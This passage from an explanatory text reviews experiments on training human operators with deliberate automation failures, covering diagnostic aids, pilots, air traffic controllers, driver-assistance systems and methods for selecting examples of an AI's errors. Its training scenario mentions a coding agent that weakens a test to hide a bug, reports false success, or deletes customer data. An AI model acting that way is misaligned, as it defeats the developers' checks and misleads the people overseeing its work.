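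Operators who still have access to the old version can also use it for the riskiest cases. Sheng and Lu tried this by sending 10% of cases back to the old model, chosen using signals such as the new model's confidence. Accuracy showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of the three combinations of update and task they reported. Sending a case back corrects the new model's error only if the old model was right, and it discards the new model's answer even when that answer was better.

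## Training operators with deliberate failures

Operators may wait a long time for a failure they can learn from, but a trainer can arrange two in one morning, using a practice project where they do no harm.

Failures in training are more frequent and usually easier to see than failures at work, and trainees often know that the trainer has planned one. Training helps only if operators still use what they learned months later at work, where failures are unplanned.

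### Wrong diagnoses in training

In 2008, the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published an experiment in which 24 people used a diagnostic aid to supervise a simulated life-support system, the same one that Reichenbach's students later used with a similar aid. All the participants heard in training that the aid might fail. Half also received some wrong diagnoses during training, while the others practised with an aid that was always right.

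In the test that followed, the people who had received wrong diagnoses checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. Both groups knew that the aid was imperfect, so seeing it fail was more effective than only knowing that it could.

Near the end, the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and five participants (21%) accepted it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Those five had generally checked less than the others. Five errors are too few to show whether the training prevented any, because with 12 people in each group, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance about a third of the time.

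The researchers concluded that training with failures reduces complacency but may not remove it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years later, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's advice replace one's own check of the evidence. It also finds that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, which even experts show. The conclusions about training are compatible if it makes people check more but some still accept wrong advice. Simple practice may fail because reliable automation rarely fails during it.

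### Missed faults in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a companion experiment that tested training with a different failure, in which the aid failed to report a fault. The results cover 23 engineering students, who first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour. For about half of them, it missed two of the ten faults. All the students had to write down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback every 20 minutes, so they would hear about any fault they had overlooked.

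The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among students who had only been warned, 80% failed to respond before a reading went far out of range, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The groups were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

While the aid reported no problem, the trained students opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. This extra checking may not fully explain why they did better, because students who caught the fault the aid missed hadn't opened significantly more readings than those who overlooked it.

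When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the untrained students and 18% of the trained ones overlooked it. The untrained students had learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the others had from the training. The training therefore mainly protected people from the first-failure effect.

That can still be worth a lot. Suppose an overlooked first failure takes ten hours to repair. Cutting the chance of overlooking it from 80% to 18% saves an average of 6.2 hours per operator, far more than an hour spent on training. But if operators without training catch up after their first failure, the saving comes only once. The case for training is much stronger where a first failure could bring down an aircraft, because catching up afterwards would be too late.

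Training with misses did not help students catch wrong diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's advice. At the end of the test, 74% of all students accepted a wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues had found the reverse in an earlier analysis, where people who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong.

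Operators thus changed only the checks that would have caught the kind of failure they had seen in training. Bahner and colleagues recommend that trainers include failures of every function the automation performs. This is practical for an aid with two functions but harder for a coding agent, which searches, plans, edits, tests and summarises, and can go wrong in several ways at each.

### When the test comes a week later

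The Berlin students took the test on the same day they trained with the aid. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) tested 45 people a week after training them for three and a half hours on a similar simulation. During training, some had an aid that worked perfectly, some had one that often missed faults, and some had one that detected faults but often gave the wrong cause. In the three-hour test, everyone encountered both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis.

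As in the Berlin experiments, people made many more errors when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis than when it missed a fault, and training with misses did not protect them from wrong diagnoses.

Training with misses may even have made operators more trusting. Sauer's group found very high automation bias when people trained this way received a wrong diagnosis, whereas in the Berlin experiment the same kind of training had not changed how often people accepted wrong diagnoses. The training in Sauer's experiment was longer, which may matter. If an aid's only known weakness is that it sometimes misses problems, operators have little reason to doubt the diagnoses it gives. Sanchez's participants seem to have drawn a similar conclusion about the deer warning.

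The groups in Sauer's experiment began the test with different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared during it. The aid's behavior that day apparently affected trust more than its behavior the week before. In a related experiment, forty people trained for three hours with a system that was right either always or half the time, and the difference had no strong effect on their performance or complacency when they used it again later. Both tests lasted at least two and a half hours, so participants had time to learn the automation's current reliability from the test itself. An operator whose automation works perfectly for six months gets no reminder that it can fail, and might lose the effects of training differently.

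### What has to carry over

Suppose a trainer gives a developer a practice project in which the agent has weakened a test to hide a bug. The developer could learn that agents sometimes report success when they have failed, that this agent tampers with tests when it can't fix a bug, or how to restore the test and trace the fault.

A general expectation of failure should help with the widest range of failures, but the developer still will not know where to look. A developer who knows that the agent tampers with tests can check them, but that knowledge is useless if the agent deletes a customer's data. The repair skill helps with similar faults, but only after the developer has noticed something wrong.

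The experiments with the life-support system suggest that a general expectation of failure is the hardest of these to teach. Every student had heard that the aid could fail, and many had seen it fail, yet they did not become suspicious of its other functions.

Practised responses can also depend on the situation in which people practised them. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on events that all pilots train for, such as an engine failure during take-off. The pilots responded well when an event came as it did in training, where they knew when to expect it. When the same event came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and more varied.

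Trainers can make practice less predictable. In an experiment published in 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise with aircraft that had become hard to control. Half practised in a predictable way, and the other half faced varied problems without warning. The second group coped better with a later surprise. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the experiment had so few pilots, but the result fits what Casner found.

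A training exercise titled "find the weakened test" would therefore teach a developer very little about noticing one. A better exercise would hide the failure among 30 ordinary pieces of work, vary what goes wrong, and include some batches with no failure. The trainer should then go through the results with the trainee, because someone who misses a failure and isn't told about it only gets more practice at trusting the agent.

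### Telling operators when to expect failures

It might be simpler to tell operators the conditions under which automation fails. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tried this with air traffic controllers. In a simulation, the controllers used an automated tool to help them spot aircraft on course to come too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "Free Flight" scenarios, where some aircraft left their planned routes. One group learned before the simulation that the tool would be less reliable in those scenarios.

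As intended, the controllers with this training trusted the tool less in Free Flight, but they did not perform better overall. They detected more of the real conflicts but also reported more that did not exist. In terms of signal detection theory, they had lowered their threshold for reporting a conflict without getting better at telling conflicts from safe traffic. A lower threshold can still be worthwhile in air traffic control, because a missed conflict is far more harmful than an unnecessary warning.

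The trained controllers were more likely than the others to accept the tool's judgements without question, which was usually the right thing to do, so training had not made them suspicious of the tool in general. Their trust ratings had no clear relationship to how readily they accepted its judgements, whereas the two were related in the untrained group. Perhaps the trained controllers followed what they knew about the tool instead of how they felt about it. Masalonis measured acceptance by asking the controllers how they had used the information, and their answers may not match what they did.

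The training was brief and only described the condition, so the study can't show whether practice with examples of the tool's mistakes would have made controllers better at finding conflicts.

### Training compared with months of driving

Drivers mostly learn about their cars' automation by using it. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), in *Longer-term exposure vs training*, followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. The drivers took a test six times in six months, which Carney, Gaspar and colleagues describe in a fuller report on the study, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022). The test had 20 true-or-false questions, such as whether the system reacts to a traffic cone in the road, and three traffic scenes in which drivers predicted what the car would do. Drivers also rated their confidence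 in each true-or-false answer.

The self-taught drivers' scores improved, mostly because they learned more about what the system couldn't do. But after six months they still knew less than people in an earlier study who had received a short, thorough introduction. AAA (2022), the American motoring organisation, also reports that a small group of the self-taught drivers became overconfident, wrongly believing that their time on the road had made them experts.

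The comparison probably overstates the benefit of training. The earlier researchers created the groups with strong and weak understanding partly by screening people and partly by training them, so some members of the strong group may have understood the system well before the training began. The self-taught drivers also had a more realistic disadvantage. Many of the system's limits appear only in edge cases, rare situations that the system can't handle, and six months of ordinary driving may not include them. Knowledge of limits that drivers never experience also tends to fade.

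Simulators can produce edge cases, so drivers don't need to wait to meet them on the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023) studied advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) by giving drivers different amounts and types of edge cases over repeated simulator drives. Goldin (2023) reports in *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* that drivers who met edge cases as well as routine events understood cruise control better. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, likewise found that training improved drivers' knowledge of what their systems could and couldn't do.

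It is much less clear whether this knowledge makes people drive more safely. At the end of the six months, Carney and colleagues tested drivers on several edge cases in a simulator, and the drivers' scores on the knowledge test did not predict how they responded. In the earlier study, however, people with weak understanding had reacted to edge cases more slowly or not at all.

The results may differ because of who took part. The earlier study compared two groups at opposite extremes, where even a modest relationship would show up. The new car owners differed less from one another, and the COVID-19 pandemic kept nine of the 39 from doing the simulator drive. So knowledge may matter, but not enough to detect among the remaining 30 fairly similar drivers.

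In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman (2023) writes that the wider evidence is mixed on whether knowing a system's limits changes how much drivers trust and rely on it. She adds that teaching these limits may not be practical, because a manual can contain dozens of them and a software update can change the list overnight. Zhang and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how training affects driving on real roads.

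### When training makes failures seem too common

In the Berlin experiment on missed faults, the aid failed on two of ten faults in training. If a developer trains on ten tasks with two failures, then uses an agent that fails on one task in 200, they will expect about 40 times as many failures as actually occur if they judge the agent's failure rate from the training.

Under the square-root rule for how often to check, they would then check about 6.3 times too often and lose 3.2 times the minimum time to checks and failures combined. An operator who underestimates the number of failures by a factor of 40 would lose the same amount of time. Under that rule, training that replaces complacency with equally exaggerated suspicion would not reduce the time lost.

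Ordinary experience corrects the exaggeration slowly. A Bayesian who begins with *p* = *q* = 1 and sees eight successes and two failures in training estimates the agent's reliability at 9/12, or 75%. They would need another 288 consecutive successes to reach 99%, which would take nearly six working weeks at ten tasks a day. In the meantime, they might decide the agent isn't worth using.

The experiments offer some evidence that a failure need not cause such an overreaction. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the early failure led students to check more, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. When the aid failed again at the end, their trust fell less than it had the first time. The early failure may have prepared them for later ones, although their trust was also lower to begin with, so it had less room to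 fall.

These students could not stop using the aid, however, and checking took only a few clicks. Needless distrust would harm developers more, because they can abandon an agent, and reading all its code takes much longer.

Trainers can reduce the problem by telling operators that the failures were deliberate and giving the best available estimate of how often failures happen in normal use. Operators can then learn what failures look like from the training and how often to expect them from the estimate. They may still remember two vivid failures better than a figure of 0.5%, and none of these experiments tested whether such an explanation works.

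### Learning from one's own errors

Researchers on workplace training have much more evidence about a different method, error management training, in which learners explore a task with little guidance and the instructor encourages them to make errors and learn from them. For example, an instructor might tell someone learning a spreadsheet program that errors are a useful part of learning, then ask them to produce a chart without step-by-step instructions.

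These errors are the learner's own, not the machine's. The spreadsheet follows the learner's instructions, and the learner discovers that the instructions were wrong. When an aid gives a wrong diagnosis, the operator has made no error until they accept it.

In a 2008 meta-analysis, Nina Keith and Michael Frese combined 24 studies of error management training, with 2,183 participants. The studies compared it with training that kept people from making errors, or with free exploration in which nobody encouraged errors. On average, people trained with error management performed better by 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the error management group did better than 67% of the comparison group.

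The benefit was larger after training (0.56 standard deviations) than during it. It was largest (0.80) for new tasks that differed in structure from the training tasks, and smaller for tasks that resembled them. This matters for operators because their next failure may be unlike any they saw in training.

Keith and Frese investigated the reason in a 2005 experiment. People who learned from errors became better at controlling their frustration when something went wrong, and at planning and evaluating their work. These two skills explained the method's advantage on new tasks. Both should also help an operator facing an unfamiliar automation failure, particularly in working out its cause.

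They would help less with detecting failures. A learner who makes an error usually finds out soon, because the chart looks wrong or the program shows an error message, but an operator may receive a plausible wrong answer with no sign of a problem. The effect of 0.44 is therefore not an estimate of how much deliberate automation failures would improve monitoring.

An operator can get closer to error management training by trying to make the automation fail. For example, a developer working in a copy of a project could give an agent contradictory instructions, remove a file it needs, or ask it to fix a bug that doesn't exist. The developer chooses the conditions and sees which ones make the agent fail, as a learner does when exploring a spreadsheet. This should teach more about the error boundary than watching failures someone else has prepared, but people can only try conditions they think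 of.

### Choosing examples of an AI model's errors

A trainer who has records of an AI model's answers can choose failures that are likely to be useful. Hussein Mozannar, Arvind Satyanarayan and David Sontag proposed a way to do this in 2022. They assume that people apply the lesson of an example to similar cases and otherwise do what they would have done before the training. Their algorithm repeatedly picks the example that would most improve the expected performance of the person and the AI together.

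A region with many errors isn't necessarily worth teaching. Suppose an operator normally accepts whatever the AI recommends, and compare two kinds of case:

| Kind of case | Number of cases | AI gets right | Operator would get right alone | Change if the operator takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten forms | 100 | 40 | 80 | 40 more correct |
| Long contracts | 300 | 240 | 225 | 15 fewer correct |

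The AI makes 60 errors on handwritten forms and 60 on long contracts. Teaching the operator to take over on the forms gains 40 correct answers, while teaching them to take over on the contracts loses 15. An example of a handwritten form would also be useless to an operator who already distrusts the AI on handwriting. The algorithm therefore has to account for what the operator believes and how good they are at the task, as well as where the AI fails.

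The researchers tested the method with online workers who answered questions by combining facts from several passages. For each question, the workers could give their own answer or use the AI's. Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better afterwards. This is encouraging, but those workers may have been more careful or more able to begin with.

In 2023, Mozannar and other colleagues added written descriptions of the regions, which a language model produced by comparing the cases inside a region with those outside it. In one test, people used an AI to help them decide whether blurry road pictures contained a traffic light. Training with examples and descriptions improved their accuracy by about 5%. People who received recommendations about when to rely on the AI, but no training, did worse. Training brought no such gain on the multiple-choice questions that Stringham and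 colleagues later reused.

The difference may be that most people can find a traffic light by looking at a picture again, but can't answer a question about a subject they don't know. In the table, an operator who would get only 40 of the handwritten forms right when working alone gains nothing by taking over, however well they have learned where the AI fails.

Stringham's participants also had trouble telling which questions a description covered. Several examples from just inside and just outside each region might help trainees see where it ends, though they would take more time to study.

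Choosing examples by algorithm makes them faster to update when the automation changes. A developer who has a set of cases with known answers can run the new version on them and pick new examples the same day, while an instructor who relies on experience has to wait for the new version to fail. The cases still have to resemble the operator's work. If they include no handwritten forms, the algorithm can't choose one as an example, and if the automation misreads handwriting, the operator will first learn this on the job.
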